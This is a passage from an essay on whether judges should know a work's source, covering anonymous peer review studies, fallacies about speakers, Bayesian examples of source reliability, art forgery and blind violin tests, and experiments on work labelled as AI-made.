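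Computer scientists seem to guess less often. Shah (2023), in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review*, cites a study of three conferences where reviewers offered no guess in 70% to 86% of reviews, though some may have had one in mind. When reviewers guessed, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Some reviewers look the authors up. In another study Shah cites, more than a third of reviewers at two leading conferences had searched online for a paper they were reviewing.

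Recognition usually makes blinding look less effective than it would be if it worked perfectly. Suppose that a share *u* of the blind reviewers know the authors, and that they respond to the names as much as single-blind reviewers do. Then

measured effect of blinding = (1 − *u*) × effect of knowing the name

In the ecology trial, *u* would be about 0.54 (90% of 60%), so the measured effect would be a little less than half the full effect of the name. This is only a rough guide, because a reviewer who suspects that a famous ecologist wrote a paper may be less impressed than one who knows it. Reviewers probably also recognise famous authors more easily than unknown ones, in which case famous authors, who have the most to lose from blinding, keep more of their advantage.

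The smaller, measured effect is more relevant to an editor deciding whether to adopt double-blind review, because that journal's reviewers will recognise some authors too. The full effect matters more for understanding how prestige influences judgment. Huber and colleagues came closer to measuring it because they kept their paper offline. Uchida found similar results after excluding the 17% of submissions that reviewers could have found online.

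Some journals have given up on blinding because reviewers can easily search online for a paper and find out who wrote it. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal that Blank studied, dropped blinding in 2011, partly for this reason and partly because of the cost. But blinding can still help reviewers who want to be fair, because not searching for a name is easier than ignoring one printed on the first page.

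### Should reviewers know an author's record?

Theoretical computer scientists have traditionally shown reviewers the authors' names, and Shah lists their reasons. An author's good record can reassure a reviewer who can't check a long proof, and a history of bad work can call for closer scrutiny. Names also help reviewers notice conflicts of interest or see that a suspiciously similar paper is by the same people.

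The ITCS 2023 conference tried to keep these benefits through staged unblinding. Reviewers submitted a judgment without knowing the authors' names, then saw the names and could revise it. Shah analysed 451 reviews in which the reviewer had not been able to see other people's opinions first. Reviewers changed their overall score in only 32 of them (7.1%), and the changes were not significantly related to the rank of the authors' institutions. Some of these changes probably had causes other than seeing the names, since reviewers who had said they already knew who the authors were changed 5.5% of their scores, compared with 7.5% for those who had no idea.

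Reviewers could also revise their self-rated expertise, and did so in 17 reviews. They tended to raise it when the authors' institution fitted their verdict, for example when they had praised a paper that turned out to come from a highly ranked department. The effect and the sample were both small, but the result suggests that learning who wrote a paper can make reviewers more confident without changing their minds.

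Reviewers revised few scores, which suggests that most did not need the names. But they knew that researchers would analyse any changes, and people may be reluctant to reverse an opinion they have just submitted. Reviewers who see a name first may rely on it much more, as reviewers did in the finance experiment.

Some uses of authors' names don't require reviewers to see them. *Maximizing the Quality and Reporting Standards of Autism Intervention Science* warns that anonymity prevents reviewers from comparing a clinical trial report with the plan the researchers registered in advance. This is a serious problem because researchers sometimes change what they measure after seeing the results. The paper suggests that editors could make the comparison themselves or give reviewers a copy of the registration with the names removed. Editors can also check for conflicts of interest. An author's track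 record is harder to replace when nobody has time to check a proof.

### Open review

Supporters of open review want more disclosure. In the fullest form of open review, authors and reviewers know one another's names, so reviewers have to answer for what they write. This could discourage careless or spiteful reviews, which hiding authors' names does not prevent.

Fox replies that there is little evidence that naming reviewers improves their reviews, and that fewer people agree to review when journals name them. In the ecology trial, however, people were more willing to review anonymous papers, which shortened the average wait for a decision by about three and a half days. An earlier randomised trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, found that 43% of reviewers signed their reviews when asked to, and that signed reviews were no better than unsigned ones. Reviews of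 blinded manuscripts scored somewhat higher, at 3.5 against 3.1 on a five-point scale, but Shah cites a later trial that found no difference.

Open review could also make the prestige effect worse. A junior researcher who has to sign a review may soften harsh criticism of a powerful professor's paper for fear of retaliation, but has much less to fear from an unknown author. Smith's reviewers in the finance experiment were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to win his favour, a motive that signed reviews would add.

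Journals can adopt parts of open review while keeping blinding. They can publish the reviews and the authors' replies alongside an accepted paper, which lets readers judge whether the criticism was fair. They can also hide all names until the editor has decided, then reveal them. But reviewers would still have to be named eventually, and Fox reports that few choose to sign their reviews when signing is optional.

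## Is a speaker's identity evidence about whether an argument is sound?

A reviewer who trusts a long proof because its author rarely makes mistakes is treating the author's name as evidence. How reasonable this is depends on what other evidence the reviewer has.

A bare verdict is a conclusion without reasons, such as "this theorem is true" or "publish this paper". Hearers who can't check it can judge it only by its source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

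An argument includes reasons that the hearer can examine. It is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Neither condition depends on who makes the argument, but the speaker's identity may still be a useful clue for someone who can't tell whether they hold.

### Attacks on the speaker

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief or argument by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether it is right. The ad hominem fallacy is answering an argument by attacking the person who made it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) describes a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive does not make the position wrong, just as her courage would not make it right if it had cost her campaign donations.

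A belief's origin can be a good reason to accept it. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, points out that people who can't work through all the moves the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated can still trust its choice because they understand how it searches. But Klement argues that a good origin supports a belief more easily than a bad one refutes it. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions by shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy, will be right about half the time. Learning that the answers came from the toy removes a reason to believe them, but does not make the opposite answers more likely. They would be more likely only if the source were wrong more often than right, which is rare.

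Losing a reason to believe something can still be serious if there were few other reasons. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses the theory that religious belief is a by-product of a human tendency to detect agents where there are none. He argues that this origin would be irrelevant if we had incontrovertible evidence that God exists, but that it matters because we don't. This is compatible with Klement's point. A hearer who stops trusting a source should fall back on the remaining evidence, which may leave a surprising claim with a low probability.

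*Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) lists questions for deciding whether a personal attack is relevant. The critic needs evidence for the accusation, and the argument has to depend on the speaker's credibility. It also matters whether the critic concludes that the argument is worthless or only that the speaker deserves less trust.

In one of Walton's examples, a parent who smokes warns a child that smoking is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child has a fair reason to question the parent's sincerity, but not to dismiss medical evidence about diseased lungs. The parent may also reasonably answer that the difficulty of quitting is another reason not to start. In court, lawyers can reasonably attack a witness's honesty because the jurors did not see the events the witness claims to have seen.

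In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock argues that personal attacks shouldn't be classed as a fallacy, because a fallacy must always be a mistake and personal attacks sometimes aren't. When the actress Brigitte Bardot called for an end to Canada's seal hunt, a fur industry executive replied by listing her French convictions for inciting hatred. According to Hitchcock, her standing was a fair target because the press had reported no arguments from her, only an appeal that attracted attention because she was famous. He considers many other personal attacks offensive but not fallacious, because the attackers don't mean them as proof that an argument fails.

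An attack on a speaker can influence an audience even when nobody intends it as proof. Yap, in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, argues that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise it as irrelevant. If so, telling readers to ignore a speaker's character may not be enough, and they would be safer checking the argument before they learn whose it is.

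### When does an argument screen off its source?

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent. If each makes a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it, a listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. But if both then present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist has at most a minor advantage. Arguments still matter, however, when the speakers' credentials are known. If two physicists with equal credentials disagree, and one gives a detailed explanation while the other relies on unsupported assumptions, the listener has good reason to prefer the first physicist's claim.

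Yudkowsky expresses the claim as an equation:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

An argument screens off its source if, given the argument, learning that an expert believes the claim doesn't change the probability that it is true. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Expert belief and truth still tend to go together, but the expert's belief adds no evidence once the argument is fully known.

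Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, Yudkowsky assumes that the truth affects what experts believe only by providing them with good arguments.

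The equation is only as reliable as this assumption. Experts may know things that they leave out of the argument. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a leading authority is more likely to have heard of any counterevidence, so an authority's failure to mention any is more reassuring than a beginner's. Judging a step in the argument may also take intuition that comes only from decades of experience. Yudkowsky would therefore give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself. But he also holds that "algebra trumps authority" and reports finding a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

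A more common problem is that readers can't check every step, so they know only how good the argument seems. The speaker's identity can still help them judge whether it is sound. Similarly, if you hear a hiss that could be the sprinkler or the wind, and the sprinkler runs only at night, knowing the time would help you guess whether the pavement is slippery.

Many premises are also reports that a reader has to take on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument, noting that a liar's testimony deserves little credit but a liar's argument may still be valid. A scientific paper usually contains both. A reviewer can follow the reasoning from the data to the conclusion, but that reasoning can't show whether the authors really collected the data, so their honesty is still relevant even if it doesn't affect the logic.

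### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman considers how a novice who knows too little about a subject to settle a question alone could choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials, signs of bias and track records. Hiding who the experts are would leave the arguments intact but remove most of the other evidence.

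The arguments alone may not help a novice much. A novice who can't assess the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Blinding does not solve this problem, since hiding the speaker's name does not make the argument less polished.

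Counting the experts who agree can be misleading if they aren't independent. Suppose a specialist endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If the claim starts out equally likely to be true or false, one endorsement raises its probability to 80%. An endorsement from a second, independent specialist raises it to 94%. If the second specialist just repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%.

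Goldman argues that a second expert's opinion adds nothing if that expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady's objection doesn't affect the calculations above, because they stipulate that the second specialist copies everything. In real life, a follower may have chosen a leader for good reasons, and that choice is then some evidence that the leader is reliable. A novice needs to know something about the experts to tell these cases apart, and anonymity could hide the fact that five apparently separate opinions come from one professor's former students.

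Anonymity can also conceal financial interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Friedberg and colleagues reviewed published research on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. The sponsor is a useful clue either way, and a journal can disclose it while hiding the authors' names.

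Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice can't tell today whether an astronomer is right to predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind probably has expertise, even if the novice never learns how they do it. But jurors can't look up the records of expert witnesses, and moral questions may never have an answer that everyone can see.

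### Combining the message with the source

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, propose that many textbook fallacies are forms of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't" is a weak argument. "This drug is safe, because the *Lancet* has reported 50 studies that found no side effects" has the same form but is much stronger, because 50 studies would probably have found any serious problem. It also matters that the report comes from a leading medical journal, since most readers will never see the studies.

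Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, add the source to this approach. Their model uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, and averages over whether the source is reliable or unreliable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a source reports the evidence accurately, and that otherwise its report is no better than a coin toss. Even if the evidence would settle the question, the source has an 80% chance of giving a favourable report when the claim is true and a 20% chance when it is false. A hearer who started at 50% confidence should not become more than 80% confident, however impressive the reported evidence sounds.

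Hahn and colleagues tested a model of how people combine the strength of evidence with the reliability of its source. They gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues, including one in which a speaker said a drug was safe because either one or fifty experiments had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email from an "exciting news" address. Students thought the listener should be more convinced by stronger evidence and by a more reliable source, and the source made the larger difference. As the model predicted, stronger evidence made more difference when it came from a reliable source.

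In a second experiment, 120 undergraduates read one of three arguments for an energy drink, from either a consumer watchdog or a junk email. The source made a significant difference only for the middling argument, which relied on praise from athletes, and not for the strongest, which cited scientific tests, or the weakest, which was mostly about bubbles. This pattern fits the model but only weakly supports it, because the model allows the source to matter either more or less as the evidence improves. The experiments show that people consider both message and source, but not that they give each the right weight.

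### Two sources and one fallible reader

Suppose source A's arguments are sound 90% of the time and source B's are sound 50% of the time. A reader checks arguments from both sources and accepts 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones.

Out of 100 arguments from A, the reader passes 81 of the 90 sound ones and 3 of the 10 unsound ones, so an argument from A that passes is 96% likely to be sound (81 out of 84). Out of 100 arguments from B, the reader passes 45 sound ones and 15 unsound ones, so an argument from B that passes is 75% likely to be sound (45 out of 60). A blind reader who sees equal numbers of arguments from A and B can conclude only that a passing argument is 87.5% likely to be sound (126 out of 144).

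| Chance that the argument is sound | From A | From B | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| If it passes | 96% | 75% | 87.5% |
| If it fails | 56% | 12.5% | 25% |

In the bottom row, an argument from A that fails the reader's check is still more likely to be sound than not, because the reader wrongly rejects 9 of A's sound arguments and rightly rejects only 7 unsound ones. A's record is strong enough that a reader who knows it should trust it over their own check.

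The same results follow from a short formula:

odds after a pass = odds from the record × (share of sound arguments that pass ÷ share of unsound arguments that pass)

For A, the record gives odds of 9 to 1 and the check multiplies them by 3, to 27 to 1, or 96%. The source matters less as the check improves. If a reader passes 99% of sound arguments and 1% of unsound ones, an argument that passes is 99.9% likely to be sound if it came from A and 99% likely if it came from B. If a reader passed every sound argument and no unsound ones, the argument would screen off its source completely, meaning that knowing the source would add nothing.

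Now suppose A's name makes the reader careless, so that 60% of A's unsound arguments pass instead of 30%. The reader then passes 81 sound arguments and 6 unsound ones, twice as many unsound ones as before, and the chance that a passed argument is sound falls from 96% to 93%. A reader who doesn't notice the carelessness will still believe the chance is 96%, in effect counting A's reputation twice, once during the check and again in the final estimate. A reader who checks the arguments blind and considers A's record afterwards, as in staged unblinding, gets back to 96%.

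Adding the record after a blind check also brings back B's disadvantage. Suppose an editor receives 100 arguments from each source and publishes any that are at least 80% likely to be sound. If the editor adds the record after the blind check, they publish all 84 of A's arguments that passed, including 3 unsound ones, and none of B's. If the editor never learns the source, they publish all 144 arguments that passed, including 18 unsound ones. Permanent blinding therefore gives readers 45 more sound arguments and 15 more unsound ones, all from B. That might be acceptable for a philosophy journal but not for a manual of drug doses.

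### How safe are the assumptions?

The example assumes that a blind reader catches errors from either source equally well, but a skilled author's mistakes may be harder to spot. If 60% of A's unsound arguments pass even without a name, hiding the name can't restore the 96%, and a reader who adds A's record after a blind check will be overconfident. An experimenter could test whether A's errors pass because readers are careless or because the errors are subtle by giving readers the same flawed arguments with and without A's name. This comparison assumes that readers understand the arguments the same way in both conditions, though Asch argued that a name can change what words mean.

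The reader also needs an accurate record of each source. If earlier readers saw A's name and checked carelessly, they passed 87% of A's arguments. Someone who thinks they checked with normal care, which passes 90% of sound arguments and 30% of unsound ones, will conclude that 95% of A's arguments are sound, since 90% of 95 plus 30% of 5 is also 87. A's reputation then improves even though A's work has not. Evidence from outside the review process, like Goldman's eclipse, does not have this problem. A record may also apply only to the subject in which the author earned it.

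Knowing an author's name can make a reader more careful as well as less careful, and theoretical computer scientists give the added care as one reason for showing names to reviewers. If B's name led the reader to check harder and pass only 10% of B's unsound arguments, an argument of B's that passed would have a 90% chance of being sound, instead of 75%. Blind readers lose this benefit unless they check everything that carefully. An editor who knows the names could keep the extra scrutiny by sending B's work to more reviewers without telling them why.

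Finally, the reader has to know how reliable their own checking is. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) describes a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness, but he should become less confident in the diagnosis. Philosophers call evidence about one's own reasoning higher-order evidence.

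The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the more extreme case of a pilot at an altitude where thin air leaves people feeling clear-headed but able to do the necessary calculations correctly only half the time. A reader in a similar state might accept half of all arguments, whether or not they were sound. The reader's check would then provide no evidence, so the best estimates would remain the original 90% for A and 50% for B. Hiding the source therefore deprives readers of more information when their own checks are less reliable.

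Another person's bare verdict can be higher-order evidence too. In Christensen's best-known example, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, so Christensen thinks each should consider the two answers about equally likely. If one friend had a poor record, the other would have less reason to doubt their own answer. The source matters even though both friends did the whole calculation, because either could have made a mistake.

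Christensen thinks this could affect even a perfect reasoner. Suppose she receives strong but misleading evidence that someone has given her a drug that makes people confident in wrong answers. She should become less confident in her conclusion, even though her reasoning is flawless. On this view, the perfect checker in the example can ignore the source only if she also has good reason to believe that her checking is perfect. Schwarz, in *Christensen on ideal rationality*, is inclined to agree about ordinary thinkers but denies that an ideally rational one should lose confidence. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, argues that different answers can be true in different contexts, because context changes what words like "ought" refer to.

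Reviewers make mistakes like anyone else, so they have reason to doubt their own judgment however this dispute is settled. But few of them know what share of unsound arguments they accept. A journal could measure this by sending them arguments with planted mistakes, and the results would also show how much it could lose by hiding authors' records.

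## Is where a work came from part of its value?

A reader who could check an argument perfectly would not need to know who wrote it. Paintings may be different, because someone could see everything visible in one and still want to know who painted it. Philosophers disagree about whether this wish is reasonable or just snobbish.

Their usual example is Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who passed off his own pictures as Johannes Vermeer's. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius called one of them, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft". According to Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979), Van Meegeren wanted revenge on critics who had dismissed his work, and planned to let them praise the picture before revealing that it was his. He used old canvases and badger-hair brushes, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment, and found a way to make the surface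 crack like old paint. But the forgery made so much money that he kept quiet and painted more.

Van Meegeren's forgeries came to light because he confessed, not because anyone detected them by looking at the pictures. One of his fake Vermeers had reached the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and in 1945 Dutch investigators arrested Van Meegeren as a collaborator. According to an account in the New Statesman (2021), after six weeks in jail he announced that he had painted it himself, along with five other Vermeers and two De Hooghs. No one believed him, so he painted a new picture in front of the investigators to demonstrate his methods. He received a one-year sentence for forgery and died in December 1947.

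His confession did not change the paint on the *Emmaus*. But the art historian Bernard Berenson said that once someone calls a picture a forgery, "we actually see the object as less and less beautiful" (quoted in The Art Newspaper, 2006). If the experts were right to admire the picture before he confessed, what did it lose when he did?

The writer Arthur Koestler thought that a picture's beauty doesn't depend on who painted it, and that a buyer who wants an original but not a copy they can't tell from it is confused or a snob. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* summarises his view as saying that attribution concerns rarity, which matters for postage stamps but not for art. The Brooklyn Rail's *Art Placebo* (2013) describes a similar argument by the critic Blake Gopnik. If a forgery fools an expert and gives pleasure, it must be doing something with the original artist's ideas, and is therefore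 as good as the artist's own work.

Actual forgeries are rarely as good as originals. One objection to Gopnik, in New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), is that nobody ever comes across a forgery with all the qualities of its original. In *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, Irvin (2007) mentions the limp hands and the light from inconsistent directions in Van Meegeren's pictures. Dutton thinks the *Emmaus* was at least a plausible Vermeer but some later forgeries were dreadful. Experts accepted them partly because they resembled the earlier forgeries, which by then counted as genuine. Some of the admiration therefore came from the prestige of Vermeer's name, which helped people overlook visible faults. But this doesn't settle what would be wrong with a forgery without such faults.

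### Originality and the trained eye

In 1965 the philosopher Alfred Lessing agreed with Koestler that being a forgery makes no difference to a picture's beauty. He thought a forgery lacked originality, which he judged by comparing an artist's or school's whole output with what came before. Vermeer's style was an achievement in the seventeenth century, but a new picture in that style added nothing to the history of art in 1937.

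Someone who believes that only what we perceive counts can accept all of this. Originality is a fact about art history, and a museum label could state it without changing how the picture looks. The philosopher Tomas Kulka accounted for both appearance and originality by separating aesthetic value, which we judge by sight alone, from artistic value, which depends on a work's place in history. Lessing also faulted forgeries for using a style that does not belong to their own time, but Irvin points out that if Georges Braque had sold one of his Cubist paintings as a Picasso, it would have been a forgery in an up-to-date style.

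Nelson Goodman argued in 1968 that knowing which of two pictures is the original and which is the copy already makes an aesthetic difference, even if you know only because a laboratory told you and can't see any difference yourself. He reasoned that the knowledge changes how you should look at the pictures. You can now search for differences, and the search may train you to see them. He did not claim that the copy must be worse.

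The figures in Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers have heavy-lidded, sunken eyes that do not appear in Vermeer's own work, and this difference is easier to notice once you know which pictures are forgeries. Irvin argues that undetected forgeries make genuine works harder to understand. Anyone who formed an idea of Vermeer's style from a group of pictures that included Van Meegeren's *Emmaus*, for example, would understand the genuine Vermeers less well.

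In a passage quoted in *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, the philosopher Gregory Currie holds that an original and a copy differ in an aesthetically relevant way only if they differ perceptibly. On this view, the laboratory report is only a hint about where to look, and if the copy is perfect, the viewer will never find a difference. *Art, Authenticity in*, an encyclopedia article, similarly objects that Goodman confuses an aesthetic difference with an aesthetically relevant one.

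This reply succeeds against anyone who uses Goodman's argument to rank an original above a perfect copy, though Goodman himself did not use it that way. But his point about training still holds, and it applies to blinding too. People who judge only unlabelled pictures never find out when they were wrong. A student who looks first without a label, then learns the attribution and looks again, gets both an unprejudiced first impression and the training.

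### A painting as a performance

Dutton's argument begins with a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Then Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, although the sound has not changed. Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he was admiring a feat of piano playing that never took place.

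Dutton sees every work of art as partly a performance, in which someone solves problems within limits. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi used the cloak to cover the robe. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but won't see how the painter solved the problem. A forgery conceals what its maker did. Van Meegeren imitated a style that Vermeer had developed three centuries earlier. Dutton considers this a real achievement, but a different kind from Vermeer's.

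Crediting a work to the wrong artist does not always misrepresent the achievement. Dutton thinks that some stanzas by Keats would need little reappraisal if Shelley turned out to have written them. A musician can also deceive an audience without any false credit, by promising to improvise and then playing a piece they composed beforehand. Dutton's argument therefore gives judges a reason to know how someone made a work, but not necessarily how famous that person is.

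Irvin answers with the case of a painter who is losing her sight and can see only a small part of the canvas at a time through a magnifying glass. Critics notice that two passages of the painting clash. Learning about her eyesight may make them admire her more and blame her less, but the clash is still a flaw in the painting. Someone who thinks only perception counts could similarly respond to Smith's disappointment by saying that he was wrong about the pianist but the recording sounds as good as ever.

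Dutton replies that no informed listener hears just a series of pretty sounds, because listening to music includes hearing someone play it. That may well be how people listen, but a judge can still answer separately how good the recording sounds and how well the pianist played. What Jones says changes only the second answer. Much of the dispute is about which question people mean when they ask whether a recording is good.

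### Why people value originals

In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments on why people value original artworks more than identical duplicates. They tested two possible reasons: making the original was a unique creative act, and the artist physically touched it, which psychologists call contagion.

Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and they tended to value the paintings about equally. The others heard that the second artist had copied the first, and they gave the first painting an especially high value and the second an especially low one. Both groups saw the same pictures, so the difference came from the story about how the artists had made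 them.

In the other experiment, 256 people read about either a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more when the sculptor had worked on it by hand than when machinery had done much of the work. The effect was even stronger when the sculptor had made only one. Whether the craftsman had worked by hand mattered far less for the furniture.

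The painting experiment fits Dutton's view that people care about achievement. The sculpture experiment is harder to interpret, because working by hand may suggest more skill as well as more contact with the artist. *The Mind in the Object* offers another explanation, that people value symbolic objects as expressions of a human mind. Its experiments found an effect that neither touch, scarcity, nor creative performance could explain.

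These studies show what people think makes art valuable, but not whether they are right. Participants estimating a price may also have been guessing what other people would pay. Koestler could accept all the results and reply that they show snobbery is common.

### Old violins and new ones

The reputation of old Italian violins is easier to test because it includes a claim about sound. Many musicians believe that instruments by Antonio Stradivari and his contemporaries sound better than modern ones and carry better in a concert hall.

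In a 2012 study, the acoustics researcher Claudia Fritz, the violin maker Joseph Curtin and their colleagues asked 21 violinists to compare three new violins with two by Stradivari and one by Guarneri del Gesù. The Strad reports that in one test the violinists played all six and chose which they would like to take home. They wore goggles in a dimly lit hotel room, and the researchers put perfume on the chin rests to hide any smell of old wood or varnish. According to Discover, the people who handed over the violins didn't know which was which either. This was a useful precaution because Curtin makes new violins.

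Bushwick's *Stradivarius Fails Sound Test versus Newbie Violins* describes a test in which players could not reliably tell old violins from new ones and the most popular violin was new, although the old ones were worth about a hundred times as much.

Critics said the experiment was poorly controlled, so the researchers ran another with ten soloists. They began with 13 new and 9 old violins and narrowed them to the six most promising of each, according to Physics Today's *Professional violinists still can't distinguish a new instrument from a classic* (2014). The soloists again tended to prefer new instruments, and *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014) reports that they did no better than chance at telling which were old.

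Another objection was that listeners, not players, should judge the sound. Curtin and Fritz replied in *Response to criticisms of Preferences among old and new violins* that judging the sound had not been their aim. They later tested listeners with colleagues in *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (2017), where audiences in concert halls compared three violins by Stradivari with three new ones. The new violins carried better, and listeners generally preferred them.

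Tests of a few dozen instruments can't rule out that some Stradivari sounds better than every modern violin. But the results are strong evidence against the belief that old Italian violins generally sound better, and only blind tests could have provided it. The results don't count against a collector who wants a violin because Stradivari made it, since that collector cares about the instrument's history, which can't be heard in a blind test.

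### When should a judge know the source?

One way to tell the two kinds of case apart is to ask whether the correct answer to the judge's question could differ between two works that have different origins but are identical in every way the judge could inspect. If it could, the source is part of what the judge is assessing, and hiding it removes a relevant fact. Otherwise, the source is at most a clue, and hiding it removes a possible bias.

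| Question | Could the answer differ for identical works? | Effect of blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Does this violin carry to the back of the hall? | No | Removes possible bias |
| How well did this pianist play? | Yes, if engineers speeded up one recording | Removes a relevant fact |
| Is this moral argument valid? | No | Removes possible bias |
| Is this confession sincere? | Yes, if one speaker is acting | Removes a relevant fact |

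People can ask several questions about the same work, so the test applies to each question rather than to the whole work. It is also harder to apply to some judgments about beauty. As Irvin explains, Kendall Walton argued in 1970 that a work's aesthetic properties depend on the category it belongs to. The same picture might be daring for Delft in the 1660s but timid for Paris in 1910. An organiser can often deal with this by revealing only the relevant facts. For example, the organiser could tell judges when and where a picture was painted but not who painted it, or that engineers had altered a recording but not who was playing.

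### Pictures and stories labelled as AI-made

The same test helps to interpret experiments in which people are told that an AI made a picture or wrote a story. Haverals and Martin asked readers how well passages fit a style, and identical passages fit a style equally well whoever wrote them. The labels' influence was therefore a bias, except where readers reasonably took Queneau's name as a clue. Haverals and Martin also used AI models as judges, and the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, 2.5 times as much as they shifted people's.

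In other experiments, people rate qualities that may depend on the maker. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which labelling a painting as AI-made lowered ratings of its beauty, profundity and worth. A lower rating for worth could be reasonable if people value human achievement, but it would be harder to defend one for the arrangement of colours. The review also cites a study that used staged unblinding, in which people rated an image without knowing its maker, then lowered their opinion of it on learning that an AI had made it. The revision alone can't show whether they were correcting a mistake about achievement or giving in to prejudice.

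In *Know Your Author*, labelling stories as written by a human or an AI had little clear effect on ratings but strongly affected how long readers thought the stories had taken to write. On average, readers estimated about two and a half hours for stories labelled as human, and far less for those labelled as AI. Readers who imagined more effort enjoyed the stories more, even when they believed an AI was the author. The imagined effort may have increased their enjoyment, or they may have assumed that a story they enjoyed had taken more work.

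Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern without any labels. In a 2024 online test, 11,123 people judged whether humans or AI had made each of 50 pictures, then named a favourite. They judged their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The association was about as strong for favourites that an AI had made. Because people chose their favourite last, they may have favoured pictures they already believed were human-made. But in a poetry experiment that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were still 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human had written it for each extra point they gave it on a seven-point scale.

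Hiding the source therefore doesn't stop people from crediting a human with an achievement. Someone who loves an AI picture while believing that a person struggled over it is in Smith's position before Jones speaks. They do enjoy the picture, but they are mistaken about what they are admiring. Learning the truth need not end their admiration. Dutton imagines listeners who come to praise recording engineers' skill, and people could likewise admire whoever built or directed an AI system, though they would then be admiring different work.

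### Arguments, confessions and promises

Moral writing can raise both kinds of question. Suppose two people send you the same letter, arguing that you should keep a promise to a dying friend even if he will never know, because the promise gave him a claim on you that does not depend on his finding out. The argument is equally good in both copies, so the writer's record is at most a clue to how good it is.

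Now suppose the letter reads "I took the money, and I am ashamed." If the thief wrote it and meant it, it is a confession. The same words could also be a line from a play, a lie to protect someone else, or a statement that a lawyer drafted for the thief to sign. Reading the words closely can't rule these out, so a blind panel could judge whether the sentence is moving but not whether anyone is sorry.

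A promise depends on its source in another way. "I will look after your children if you die" commits the person who says it, and its value to you depends on whether that person can and will do it. Even an insincere promise can be binding, so you need to know who made it, as well as whether they meant it, to hold them to it.

Many moral statements combine these elements. A politician might admit to having taken bribes, argue for stricter laws against bribery, and promise to vote for them. An editor could give only the argument to a blind panel, which might judge it more fairly than people who already like or despise her. But voters deciding whether to forgive her or trust her promise need to know who she is and what she has done.

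## How do people rate AI moral judgments when they are not told the source?

The quality of a moral argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a blind panel can assess one written by an AI. In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues proposed two such tests, both adapted from the Turing test, which a computer passes if human judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In the moral Turing test, judges read moral judgments by a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. In the comparative version, they decide which is more moral, and the machine passes if they rate it at least as highly as the human.

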